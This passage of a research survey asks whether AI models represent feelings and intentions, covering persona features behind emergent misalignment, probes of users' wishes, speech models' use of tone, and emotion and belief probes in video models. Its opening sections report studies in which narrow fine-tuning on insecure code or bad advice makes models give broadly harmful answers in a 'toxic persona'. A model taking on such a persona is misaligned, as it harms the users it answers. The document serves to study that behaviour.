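Fine-tuning may also lead a model to infer traits of the character it plays. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes an explanation of this kind, called the persona selection model. On this account, when the assistant in the training data inserts vulnerabilities into code, that is evidence that it is malicious or sarcastic, and a malicious assistant would also give bad answers about other subjects. The model would infer the intentions of the character whose lines it writes in the same way as it infers any other author's.

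The difference between the two versions does not always appear. Nadaf repeated the comparison in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, which gave harmful answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. A finer measure did show a small difference in the expected direction, as the first training step on insecure code made harmful answers more probable, relative to harmless ones, than the first step on the educational version did. But ordinary chat data pushed the model at least as strongly in that direction, so this is weak evidence that the model inferred intention.

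### Villains and jokers

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to find the 1,000 features in GPT-4o whose activity had increased most after training on bad code or advice, then steered the model with each one.

The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly was especially active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their harmful answers. The feature became more active even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, which was too few to produce harmful answers in tests.

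Several of the other important features were about sarcasm, which makes sense if the model is inferring why someone would give bad advice. A person who says never to see a doctor may be joking, while someone who gets a technical detail wrong in a plausible way probably isn't. A feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in models trained on obviously bad advice than in models trained on subtly bad advice. The first group also gave more absurd or satirical answers, while the second was slightly more misaligned on average. The sarcasm comparison used only one training run for each dataset, but we wouldn't expect this pattern if the models only placed advice on a scale from good to bad.

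Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text related to the features that affected misalignment, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that models learn about such characters from ordinary text before anyone trains them to be assistants.

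Runjin Chen and colleagues developed a related tool called persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software computes each vector from a description of a trait, as the difference between two average activations. For "evil", one average comes from telling the model to be evil and the other from telling it to be kind. Chen's group found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models along such directions, and argued that these shifts could account for emergent misalignment.

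A vector made this way may represent evil vocabulary as well as an evil character. Nadaf avoided this problem by having a model read the same reply twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations must come from who the speaker is supposed to be. The directions found for four unrelated subjects overlapped strongly, and about 82% of what they shared lay outside the directions for writing style.

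When Nadaf removed these persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of harmful answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training examples, so the harmful answers may have disappeared because the model had learned nothing to generalize.

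### Explanations without an inferred intention

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a change of persona is the wrong explanation for emergent misalignment. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the model's activations for each of 822 test prompts and its activations for the training examples. Prompts closer to the training examples tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets.

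Li and colleagues then used a broader set of prompts to compare four fine-tuned models with models they had only instructed to be evil. The average correlation was about −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the instructed models, whose correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. Rewriting the training data as code or advice without changing its content reduced misalignment by about half on average.

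These results are good evidence that emergent misalignment isn't a complete switch to an evil character. They don't rule out inferred intention, because a model could infer that a character is malicious mostly in certain situations, whereas an instruction to be evil applies in all of them.

An explanation based on distance also has to account for why a benign purpose can matter when the code is the same. It might, since the educational requests are worded differently and could be further from the test prompts. This would be easy to check by measuring those distances.

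Fine-tuning may instead damage the safety training that had kept the model harmless, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues. Wang and colleagues' results suggest this isn't the full explanation. They trained a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the standard version. It hadn't been broadly misaligned beforehand, so the bad advice must have done more than remove a safeguard. But damage from fine-tuning is harder to rule out in Nadaf's Qwen model, where the benign purpose didn't help.

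The persona features make it plausible that inferred intention explains GPT-4o's behavior, but they represent kinds of characters rather than particular aims. For example, the same feature could activate for a villain who wants money and one who wants revenge.

### What does the sender want?

Direct probing studies of intentions are rare. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses linear probes to study how models represent the difference between rhetorical questions and requests for information. There don't seem to be any published probing studies of negotiators' hidden goals. Negotiations would suit this kind of study because a seller could write down their lowest acceptable price beforehand, which would provide a label that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the text.

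*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) is the most detailed study. In the study's messages, people share something they made, such as a birdhouse, and want either recognition or criticism. The messages come in pairs that end in identical words, and an earlier clause, such as "I'm proud of this one" or "Be blunt", shows which the sender wants.

Kwon read the activations just before the model's reply and tested each probe on phrasings it hadn't been trained on. At the best layer, the probes were 100% accurate in all six models, while a classifier that counted words was at chance. Probes also reached 99% in the base versions of two models, so their accuracy didn't depend on post-training. Only the messages from people who wanted criticism contained an explicit request, so Kwon also tested messages in which both kinds of sender asked for something. The probes were still 90% to 100% accurate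 in four models, compared with 69% for the word-count classifier.

These senders state what they want. In a harder version, the model has to infer this from whether the object is a birthday present for the sender's mother or part of a portfolio. Probes were right 87% to 95% of the time, while predictions based on word counts were right 65% of the time.

Presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios, so Kwon varied warmth separately. Probes trained on warm messages were right on neutral ones 63% to 83% of the time, which makes warmth unlikely to explain the whole result. A probe could still be detecting whether the occasion is personal or professional, much as the emotion vectors might detect situations.

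The models didn't always act on the information the probes decoded. The smallest Qwen model gave unwanted feedback to about a third of the people who wanted recognition. Steering raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 98%, but in both Qwen models that Kwon checked, it also suppressed most of the feedback that other users had explicitly requested. Steering may have made the models represent those users as wanting recognition, or it may simply have discouraged criticism. Kwon favors the first explanation because the steering direction was nearly orthogonal to one that separated replies with feedback from replies without it.

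Kwon got a weaker result for people who described a difficulty and wanted either sympathy or a solution. Probes identified which they wanted 71% to 86% of the time, compared with 57% for word counts, but steering worked no better than steering in random directions. Models may therefore represent some inferred wishes without using them much, though Kwon studied only small open models and mostly template-based messages.

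## Do speech models register tone of voice, or only the words?

Writers who want different things have to write something different, and a probe may detect the wording instead of what the writer wants. Speech avoids this problem. A customer on the phone can say "Thank you, you've been very helpful" with gratitude or with barely controlled anger, and the two transcripts will be identical. The calls differ only in paralinguistic cues, which are features of speech other than the words, such as pitch, pace, loudness and voice quality. A model that reliably tells the two calls apart must be using those cues.

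However, vocal cues only correlate with mental states. Angry people tend to speak loudly, but so do people on a bad phone line. Testing a model on speech can show whether it registers more than the words, but a further test is needed to tell whether it registers anger or only the sound that usually comes with it.

### What audio encoders keep

An audio encoder is a network that turns a recording into activations. One widely used encoder, wav2vec 2.0, learns by predicting masked segments of recordings, and developers can fine-tune it to transcribe speech. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration*, Li (2025) trained a small classifier on each layer's output to recognize emotions. The recordings came from 24 actors who said the same two sentences in eight emotions, so the classifier could not use the words to identify the emotion.

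In the original model, accuracy reached 70.6% around the fifth of twelve layers and fell to 59.4% at the last. In a version fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed speech, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 46.6%. Guessing would give 12.5%. Li suggests that the deeper layers gradually replace information about the sound with information about the words. The encoder also seemed to keep very little information about voice quality at any depth, compared with standard acoustic measurements.

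But learning to transcribe doesn't always have this effect. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, probed Whisper, an encoder trained only to produce text, using sentences that speakers had repeated in seven styles. A linear probe's accuracy at identifying the style rose from about 51% at the first layer to 83% at the last, on speakers it hadn't been trained on. One possible reason is that Whisper's transcripts include punctuation, and intonation helps distinguish a period from a question mark. The seven styles include whispering and laughing, which are easier to recognize than most emotions and aren't mental states.

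Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested whether four models that answer questions about speech represent emotion. In the three with Whisper-style encoders, probes on the information passed to the language model recognized emotions with 69% to 92% accuracy, about 28 to 35 points higher than in the same networks with random weights. The fourth, Phi-4, has a different type of encoder. On one collection of recordings, probe accuracy peaked at about 84% halfway through the encoder and then declined, as in wav2vec 2.0. On another, it never exceeded 52%. Encoders therefore differ in how well they keep a speaker's tone.

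### When words and tone disagree

An audio-language model passes an encoder's output to a language model, which can then answer questions about a recording. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, built a benchmark called LISTEN to find out whether such models rely on the words. Some of its recordings have neutral words and an emotional tone, and in others the two agree. Sarcastic recordings provide conflicts, and a last group contains only sounds such as laughs and sighs. The table shows how often models picked the right emotion from the recording alone, as a percentage:

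| | Neutral words | Words and tone agree | Words and tone conflict | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common emotion | 16.9 | 26.5 | 39.0 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.6 | 36.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 | 36.6 | 38.5 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 | 42.4 | 37.4 | 21.0 |

The models register some tone. On the neutral sentences, Gemini scored higher than the 12.8% it would have gotten by giving the same mix of answers at random. But neutral words seem to weaken the effect of tone. When Qwen2.5-Omni received a written transcript along with the recording, its accuracy on these sentences fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, even though the transcript didn't indicate the emotion. Gemini's accuracy, however, rose to 41.7% with the transcript.

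The conflict scores are harder to interpret. From the recording alone, no model did better than always giving the most common answer, but the models also did poorly when words and tone agreed, so the conflict can't be the only difficulty. The last column is more informative because, with no words to rely on, every model did worse than always giving the same answer.

*Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025) also told four models to ignore what the words meant. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) counts it among several studies in which models followed the words rather than the tone of voice.

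Low scores can also come from a refusal to describe a voice rather than an inability to hear it. In *Benchmarking Contextual and Paralinguistic Reasoning in Speech-LLMs* (Wang, Sailor and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of real-world speech, GPT-4o scored about 67 to 69 out of 100 on questions that combined the content of speech with facts about the speaker. On direct questions about the speaker's emotion or gender, or the number of speakers, it scored about 30, which was worse than systems that read a transcript. The service that provided GPT-4o had a content filter that stopped it from answering questions about speakers' characteristics.

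*Synthetic Speech, Real Signal* (2026) reports that cloned speech retained information about speakers' states in every combination of cloning system and task. For emotion, the clones typically kept 87% of the signal that classifiers could detect above chance. Across tasks, clones without the original words still kept 75%. A clone can therefore serve as a neutral version of an emotional recording only if someone has checked that the emotion is gone.

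### Hearing a tone and using it

Some models contain information about tone that they leave out of their answers. Koduru and colleagues could identify the speaking style from every layer of Qwen2-Audio's language model with 78% to 80% accuracy. But when asked to describe the tone, the model was right for only 19.7% of recordings. Another model, Chroma, described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven speaking styles, including whispering and laughing.

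Qwen2.5-Omni did much better, scoring 53.7% overall and 94% for whispers, though only 30% for sadness. Koduru and colleagues attribute the improvement to its training, which also taught it to produce speech. This is plausible, since keeping track of tone would help a model speak in a suitable one. But the two Qwen models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Peng and Nuchged measured how much of the available information about tone models use in their answers. They gave each model a transcript, then the recording, then a transcript with a note stating the tone. On one collection of emotional speech, the recording improved Audio Flamingo 3's results over the transcript alone by only 43% as much as the note did. In the most extreme case, DeSTA2.5-Audio classified every spoken question as a statement unless a note gave the intonation, although a linear probe on its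 activations separated questions from statements perfectly. In seven of the eleven combinations of model and task, the model represented the tone but underused it.

They also steered the models from one emotion toward another, which raised the share of angry recordings that Qwen2.5-Omni labeled angry from 37% to 100%. But strong steering also changed the answers for some neutral recordings. Because the steering acts late in the network and at the point where the model answers, the steering direction may represent the answer "angry" more than the speaker's anger.

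Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested whether models could choose a reply that suited the speaker's emotion. A customer-service system usually has to reply suitably rather than name the emotion. The researchers recorded the same sentence with two synthetic emotions, such as anger and sadness, and wrote a reply suited to each. In the standard test, a model heard one recording and chose between the replies. In an easier version, it heard both recordings and matched them to the replies. Guessing would give 50% in either test.

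When told to pay attention to the voice, Gemini 3 Pro was right 65.3% of the time in the standard test and 91.0% in the matching test. GPT-4o scored 53.8% and 55.9%. Seven students who had no part in the research scored between 54% and 72% in the standard test, so single sentences are hard for people to judge too.

Miller and colleagues then asked each model, in two separate checks, to name the emotion in the recording and to choose a reply when the emotion was given in writing. Gemini 3 Pro still chose the wrong reply to the recording on 26% of the items for which it had passed both checks, so it failed to combine two abilities it had shown separately. GPT-4o more often failed to recognize the emotion.

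The difference was larger in conversations of about ten turns. The words stayed the same, but the user began to sound frustrated after one of two failures by the assistant, and the right reply addressed that failure. People typically chose correctly about 90% of the time, whereas no model exceeded 55% in the standard version. Gemini 3 Flash reached 79.4% when it could match two conversations to two replies, but matching may not require recognizing an emotion. A model could work out which conversation's voice sounds more agitated at each point and pair the replies accordingly.

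### How the newest models do

Luo and colleagues tested eight models in November 2026, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Muse Spark 1.3. They produced 353 tasks, such as science and mathematics questions, in four versions each, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated synthetic voice. They told the models to ignore the content and label the voice as neutral or frustrated. For comparison, they used recordings of actors speaking neutral sentences with strong anger.

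| | Acted anger labeled frustrated | Frustrated voice with neutral words labeled frustrated | Effect of frustrated words, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.7% | 0.8% | +71 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 95.8% | 1.6% | +62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 20.8% | 0.0% | +70 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 72.6% | 0.0% | +41 |

Most of the models can therefore recognize a furious voice but miss a mildly irritated one, and they label a voice as frustrated mainly because of the words. People aren't especially good at this either. On 15-second excerpts, human listeners were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 48% to 50% for the models.

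When asked which of two recordings sounded frustrated, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro were right only 50% and 53% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. They should have done better if they could detect the frustration but needed stronger evidence to report it.

Two of the models were open, so Luo and colleagues could probe their activations. Given a frustrated and a neutral version of the same task, a linear probe on the encoder identified the frustrated one 67% of the time in Qwen2.5-Omni and 69% in MiMo-Audio. At the point where the model answers, accuracy had fallen to 61% and 54%. When the words were frustrated too, tone did affect some models' labels, at least for the most agitated voices. This suggests that tone affects the labels only when the words already make frustration plausible.

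Seven of the eight models answered the tasks equally accurately whether or not the voice sounded frustrated. This doesn't show that they stayed composed, because a model that doesn't notice frustration won't be distracted by it either. The eighth model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, was 7.7 points more accurate when the voice was frustrated, even though it almost never labeled the voice as frustrated. Either result would be misleading without a separate check of what the model had registered.

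### Neurons for particular emotions

In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) looked for individual neurons involved in recognizing emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. The neurons are in the feed-forward networks of each model's language-model component. Each neuron has a gate that controls how much it contributes, and they counted the neuron as active when the gate's value was above zero.

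They recorded the gates while the models correctly identified emotions in three collections of speech. For each neuron and emotion, they calculated how often the neuron was active. One of their most successful methods then took the difference between a neuron's two highest rates:

*score = P₁ − P₂*

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of tokens for angry speech, 35% for sad speech and less for everything else. It gets a score of 0.25 for anger and zero for the other emotions. For each emotion, the researchers chose the top 0.5% of neurons. They then set those gates to zero in one experiment and amplified them in another. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points:

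| | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off: matching emotion | −13.5 | −11.7 | −14.6 |
| Switched off: other emotions | +1.8 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Switched off: random neurons | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Amplified: matching emotion | +2.7 | +1.9 | +3.4 |
| Amplified: other emotions | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Amplified: random neurons | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The method of selecting neurons mattered a great deal. When the researchers took the neurons that were most often active for an emotion, switching them off lowered Audio Flamingo 3's score by about 35 points on that emotion and just as much on the others, so those neurons were evidently needed for the task in general. The more selective neurons clustered in the first layer, around layers 6 to 8, and around layers 19 to 22 of 28. In Qwen2.5-Omni, neurons found in one collection often affected the same emotion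 in another, though the neurons for neutral speech transferred least reliably.

This is good evidence that the models use these neurons to choose an emotion label, but weaker evidence that the neurons respond to tone. All three collections contain ordinary sentences whose words differ, and Chen, Guo and colleagues use the same three in LISTEN as examples of speech in which words and tone broadly agree. A neuron that responds to angry words would therefore pass the test, and these models rely on words so much that this is a serious possibility.

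The neurons might also affect how readily a model answers "anger". If switching them off made that answer less likely, the model would miss more angry recordings and make slightly fewer mistakes on the others, which is the pattern in the table. Amplifying them has the reverse effect. Zhao and colleagues numbered the answer options at random, so the neurons can't just favor a particular number, but they could still favor a word. Repeating the experiment with actors who say the same sentence in every emotion would rule out the first explanation. Switching off the anger neurons while the model reads typed complaints would help test the second, because a neuron that handles only tone of voice should make no difference there.

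### Steering a synthetic voice

In many recent speech generators, a language model predicts a sequence of speech tokens from a text, and a decoder turns them into sound. To steer the emotion of the speech, *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) computes emotion vectors much as researchers do for text, but with neutral speech as the baseline. *EmoShift* (2026) instead learns a vector for each emotion, and scaling the vector makes the emotion stronger or weaker. *CoCoEmo* (2026) adds vectors to produce mixed emotions. If two of three listeners heard happiness in a recording and one heard sadness, the happiness vector gets a weight of two-thirds and the sadness vector gets one-third.

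These methods can make a voice sound emotional, but researchers also choose the directions by how emotional the voice sounds. *EmoSteer-TTS* (2025), for example, uses an emotion recognizer to find the tokens that contribute most to the target emotion. Any combination of pitch and loudness that the recognizer labels as that emotion would meet this criterion.

In *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) traced how IndexTTS2, a speech generator, copies the emotion of a reference recording. They had it read the same text in the same voice with a neutral reference and with an emotional one, then patched activations from one run into the other. For each emotion, 23 to 27 attention heads and feed-forward networks, about 5% of those considered, accounted for 74% to 88% of the difference in an internal emotion score. Thirteen of these components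 were the same for anger, happiness and sadness, but their activations weren't interchangeable. Inserting activations from the wrong emotion lowered the score in 47 of 48 cases.

The patches also changed the sound. The researchers compared them with steering along the emotion direction in the last layer, at a strength that moved the internal score at least as far:

| | Pitch after patching | Other change after patching | Pitch after steering |
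|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | +2.8 semitones | 3.4 dB louder | +0.7 semitones |
| Happiness | +3.6 semitones | brighter sound | +0.8 semitones |
| Sadness | −1.0 semitones | 3.0 dB quieter | −0.2 semitones |

Steering produced only 17% to 27% of the change in pitch, so a high internal score for anger doesn't guarantee an angry voice. Because the experiment used one voice and one reference recording for each emotion, the components may carry the style of the angry recording as well as anything the system represents about anger in general.

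### A feeling, or a bundle of pitch, pace and loudness?

The results from IndexTTS2 fit either reading, because real anger and a setting for "higher and louder" would both raise the pitch and volume of a voice. Anger also affects what people say, but the user of a text-to-speech system chooses the words, so the system can't show much more than changes in pitch and volume.

Audio-language models provide some evidence for both readings. When Peng and Nuchged broke the models' activations into sparse autoencoder features, some of those that mattered most for recognizing emotion closely followed loudness, with correlations reaching 0.51 to 0.73 on acted speech in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3. But Luo and colleagues removed the influence of 18 acoustic measurements and recording length from the activations of their two open models, and probes on the middle layers of the language model could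 still pick out the frustrated voice 66% of the time in one model and 59% in the other. These layers therefore contain information beyond those measurements, but it could be about another property of the sound.

A better experiment would separate anger from its usual sound. Actors could say the same sentences in four ways: in a loud rage, in quiet, icy anger, loudly but calmly as if across a busy street, and quietly and calmly. Researchers could then average a model's activations for each and compute two directions:

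*anger = ½(rage + icy) − ½(street + calm)*

*loudness = ½(rage + street) − ½(icy + calm)*

Anger and loudness would no longer be correlated, because half of the angry recordings would be quiet and half of the calm ones loud. The actors would also need to match pitch and pace between the two loud versions and between the two quiet ones.

Even then, the anger direction might represent only a tense voice. A decisive test would add each direction to a speech-to-speech model, which chooses its own words, while it plays a customer whose washing machine has broken down. A direction that represents only vocal sounds should change the customer's delivery but not the customer's decisions. If the anger direction made the customer turn down a voucher and threaten to leave, even in a quiet voice, while the loudness direction only made the customer shout, the model would be using something much closer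 to anger than to the sound of anger.

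## Do video models represent what people on screen feel or intend?

Video shows faces, posture and actions, so it gives a model more evidence about what a person feels or intends than a voice alone. For example, a customer who refuses a voucher in a quiet voice may also clench their jaw and push the voucher back across the counter. Video also shows more surface correlates of feelings, such as weddings and car crashes.

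Researchers study two kinds of video model. Video-understanding models, such as Qwen2-VL, pass frames to a language model that answers questions about them. Video generators, such as Google's Veo 3, produce new footage, and some can continue an existing clip. The argument from prediction applies more directly to generators, because their footage has to show what people do next, but most of the evidence concerns video-understanding models.

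### A map of emotional videos

Language models arrange emotions roughly by valence and arousal. Du, Lu and colleagues looked for a similar arrangement in models' judgments about 2,180 emotional video clips, each about five seconds long (*Multimodal large language models converge on the human-like geometry of abstract emotion*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, December 2026). A model compared three clips at a time and chose the one that evoked a noticeably different emotional response. Qwen2-VL made 7.1 million choices from the videos, and Llama 3.1, which can't process video, made 5.5 million from descriptions of them, according to a 2025 preprint of the study, *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*.

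The researchers used these choices to give each clip a list of 30 numbers, none of them negative. If *xᵢ* is the list for clip *i*, the probability that a model groups clips *i* and *j* together and picks clip *k* as the odd one out is

*exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]*

Suppose *xᵢ·xⱼ* is 3 for two clips of laughing babies, and the product of either clip's list with the list for a car crash is 1. The model should pick the crash 79% of the time. Software adjusts all the lists to make the model's actual choices as probable as possible, while a penalty keeps most of the numbers near zero.

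This method uses no emotion labels, yet many of the 30 dimensions matched emotions that people had reported while watching the clips. One dimension was high for cute animals and corresponded to adoration. Another correlated with anxiety, excitement and fear. To test how well each map separated emotions, the researchers compared each clip with the average for each of 27 emotions. The right emotion was among the three closest for 70.1% of clips on Qwen2-VL's map and 72.4% on Llama's, compared with about 11% for random guessing. A description of what happens in a clip was therefore enough to sort it by emotion. Qwen2-VL may also have sorted the clips mainly by their events rather than by anyone's expression.

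The human choices in the preprint were simulated from people's ratings of the clips. For the later version, 100 people made 30,000 choices themselves, which allows a much better comparison of models with people.

Five people had also watched the clips in a brain scanner. For each pair of clips, the researchers compared how similar the brain activity was with how similar the model's 30 numbers were. In social and emotional regions, including the temporoparietal junction, Qwen2-VL's numbers matched brain activity as well as or better than people's ratings did.

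Du and colleagues tested whether a map of objects and movements might match brain activity just as well, using three alternatives: features from an image-recognition network, 73 semantic concepts and a measure of motion. Qwen2-VL's map matched better than motion almost everywhere in the brain, and better than the image features mainly in higher-level regions. According to a Chinese news report on the study, Zhao Guangli (2026) in *硅基生命？*, the match remained after the researchers removed the influence of visual, motion and general semantic information. The match is therefore unlikely to depend only on what the clips look like. But 73 concepts can't capture everything that happens in 2,180 clips, so a fuller description of the events might still explain it.

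A more basic limitation is that the prompt asked what each clip evokes, not what the people in it feel. If a bully laughs at a crying child, most viewers feel angry or sorry for the child, but the bully is amused. The dimension for fear responded to a hand pierced by an arrow, which is frightening to watch whatever the injured person feels. The map describes viewers' typical reactions, so it can't show whether the model attaches an emotion to the right person on screen.

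The map also comes from the model's choices rather than its activations. Du and colleagues chose this method partly because it works with commercial models whose activations outsiders can't record. Qwen2-VL had to describe each clip and its emotional response in writing before choosing, so it may have based its choices on its own descriptions. Researchers would still need to probe the network to find out whether it contains anything like the 30 dimensions.

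The researchers also edited videos by changing one dimension at a time. Raising a dimension for fear turned a peaceful campfire scene into one of a vehicle leaping through flames. A separate network translated the 30 numbers into input for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which redrew the frames. Because Qwen2-VL didn't produce the edited video, the result shows that the dimensions correspond to recognizable content, but not that Qwen2-VL uses them. The edit also changed the situation rather than anyone's reaction to it.

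### Two triangles and a door

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, did examine activations. They turned the false-belief task into short animations of two triangles on a map with three rooms. In one story, the white triangle enters the red room. The yellow triangle then enters the green room and either leaves its door open or closes it before the white triangle moves to the purple room. The task is to identify where the yellow triangle believes the white one is. The answer is purple if the door was open, because the yellow triangle saw the move, and red if it was closed.

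A model that follows the yellow triangle's belief should name the new room only when the door was open. The table shows how much more often people and models named it with the door open than with the door closed, in percentage points. These figures follow from the accuracies in the study, on the assumption that every wrong answer named the other room:

| | Video and written account | Video only |
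|---|---|---|
| People | 99.8 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 23.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2-VL, steered | 57.8 | 6.0 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video | −4.0 | −1.0 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video, steered | 15.4 | 5.6 |

The door made almost no difference to the unsteered models' answers when they had only the video. This was partly because the models had trouble perceiving what happened in it. On simpler questions, such as which room a triangle had entered, GPT-4o was right 76% of the time, Qwen2-VL 69% and LLaVA-Next-Video 37%. These are older models, and newer ones probably do better.

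Li and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-Next-Video statements about where the white triangle is. They trained linear probes on the output of each attention head to classify the statements as correct or incorrect, either from the yellow triangle's perspective or from that of an all-knowing observer. From the middle layers onward, many heads carried information about the yellow triangle's perspective. One head in layer 28 of LLaVA-Next-Video separated correct from incorrect statements for both perspectives.

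But the probes' training examples differed in more than the triangle's belief. For closed-door stories, the examples labeled correct came with a video from the yellow triangle's point of view, which hides everything beyond the door. Those labeled incorrect came with a video of the whole map, so a probe could succeed by detecting which video the model was processing. For open-door stories, the yellow triangle's belief matches the facts, so a probe only has to detect whether the statement is true. Neither comparison requires the model to infer the yellow triangle's belief from a view of the whole map.

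Steering is somewhat better evidence, because it made both models' answers depend more on the door. The effect was much larger when the models also had the written account, which states whether the yellow triangle can see out of its room. Steering may therefore have helped the models use that statement rather than infer anything from the animation. The result for Qwen2-VL is also less certain because the study's figures conflict. It reports that the steered model got both versions of a story right only 31.2% of the time, but based on the model's accuracy on each version, that figure should be at least 57.8%.

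### How to look inside a video generator

Most video generators use a method called diffusion. An autoencoder first compresses each training video into a smaller array of numbers, called a latent. Developers add random noise to the latents, and a transformer learns to reverse the process. To make a new video, the software starts from pure noise and changes it in small steps. In one common version, the transformer computes a direction of change *v* from the current array *Z* and the time *t*, and each step is

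*Z(t + Δt) = Z(t) + Δt · v(Z(t), t)*

After the last step, a decoder turns the finished latent into frames.

Researchers who want to probe a generator need its activations for a video whose content they already know. Vélez, Polanía and colleagues (2025), in *From Image to Video*, added noise to a real video's latent, ran the transformer once and recorded its activations. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, ran the generator backward from a real video's latent, subtracting the change at each step until they reached noise. This approximately retraces the path by which the generator would have produced that video, and they recorded every layer's activations along the way.

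One study tested whether video generators encode the difference between physically possible and impossible events. It used pairs of videos in which one video showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing or changing shape. A linear probe on the latents was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Probes on the activations of WAN, the smallest of three generators, averaged 81.3% accuracy halfway along the path, compared with 71.4% for probes on V-JEPA 2, a network trained to predict missing parts of videos.

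The latent must already contain this information, so the transformer only made it easier to read. The transformer did this without being trained to label events as possible or impossible.

In simulated videos of a thrown ball, linear regression also recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly from the activations of all three generators, with an R² of at least 0.99. For starting velocity, the R² was 0.88 in WAN and about 0.99 in the other two.

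The probe needs an accurate backward path. With 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still reproduced the original video fairly well, but the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. A probe could therefore fail to find emotion in a generator only because the researchers used too few steps.

### From velocity to intention

The generators probably encode a ball's velocity because it helps determine what later frames look like. No single frame shows velocity, and the training data didn't label it. This supports the argument from prediction, since a network trained only to generate video can learn to encode a hidden cause of what happens in it.

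Evidence that a video generator encodes physical properties doesn't show that it encodes mental causes. A few frames are enough to determine a ball's velocity, which then affects every frame that follows. But two customers can walk to a counter in exactly the same way when one wants a refund and the other wants to buy a new machine. If the training clips end before either speaks, encoding that difference wouldn't help the model generate them. The generator that Vélez and colleagues studied processes 17 frames at a time, which gives an intention little time to affect visible behavior. Physical plausibility doesn't distinguish mental states either, because angry and calm people obey the same laws of physics.

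Esmati and colleagues are also cautious, describing their results as correlational with only partial causal evidence. They added noise to one layer at a time while the generator made a video, then used the probes to estimate how implausible the result was. In WAN and one other generator, adding noise to early layers had the largest effect, although the probes worked best on later ones. But noise disrupts everything a layer does, so this doesn't show that the generator relies on the information the probes found.

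Newer generators encode more than geometry and motion. In *Gen4U*, King, Mahendran and colleagues (2026) used activations from Veo 3 to classify actions in videos and write captions. They gave the generator a generic prompt, such as "A video of a scene", so that the prompt couldn't reveal the answer. A study of emotion would need the same precaution, because a prompt about an angry customer would supply the word "angry". A caption may mention that someone looks angry, but King and colleagues didn't test for emotion or intention separately.

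If a generator represents what someone intends, its activations should contain information about what the person will do next. Bang, Chung and Kim (2026), in *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex*, gave a generator three-second videos that ten people had watched in a brain scanner. The generator's activations while it produced the next second predicted activity in the visual cortex better than its encoding of the original video did, with the largest advantage in higher-level visual areas. *Video-Mirai* (2026) reports that a decoder trained to reconstruct an upcoming frame from an ordinary generator's activations produced something closer to the current frame. When the generator had additional training in foresight, the reconstruction resembled the average of four possible continuations. Both results concern what will appear on screen, and a generator could predict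 that a hand will keep moving without representing what the person is reaching for.

A brief search found no study that probes a video generator for what a person on screen feels or intends. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) examines models that generate human movement, but it probes them for physics, not mental states.

### An experiment with moving shapes

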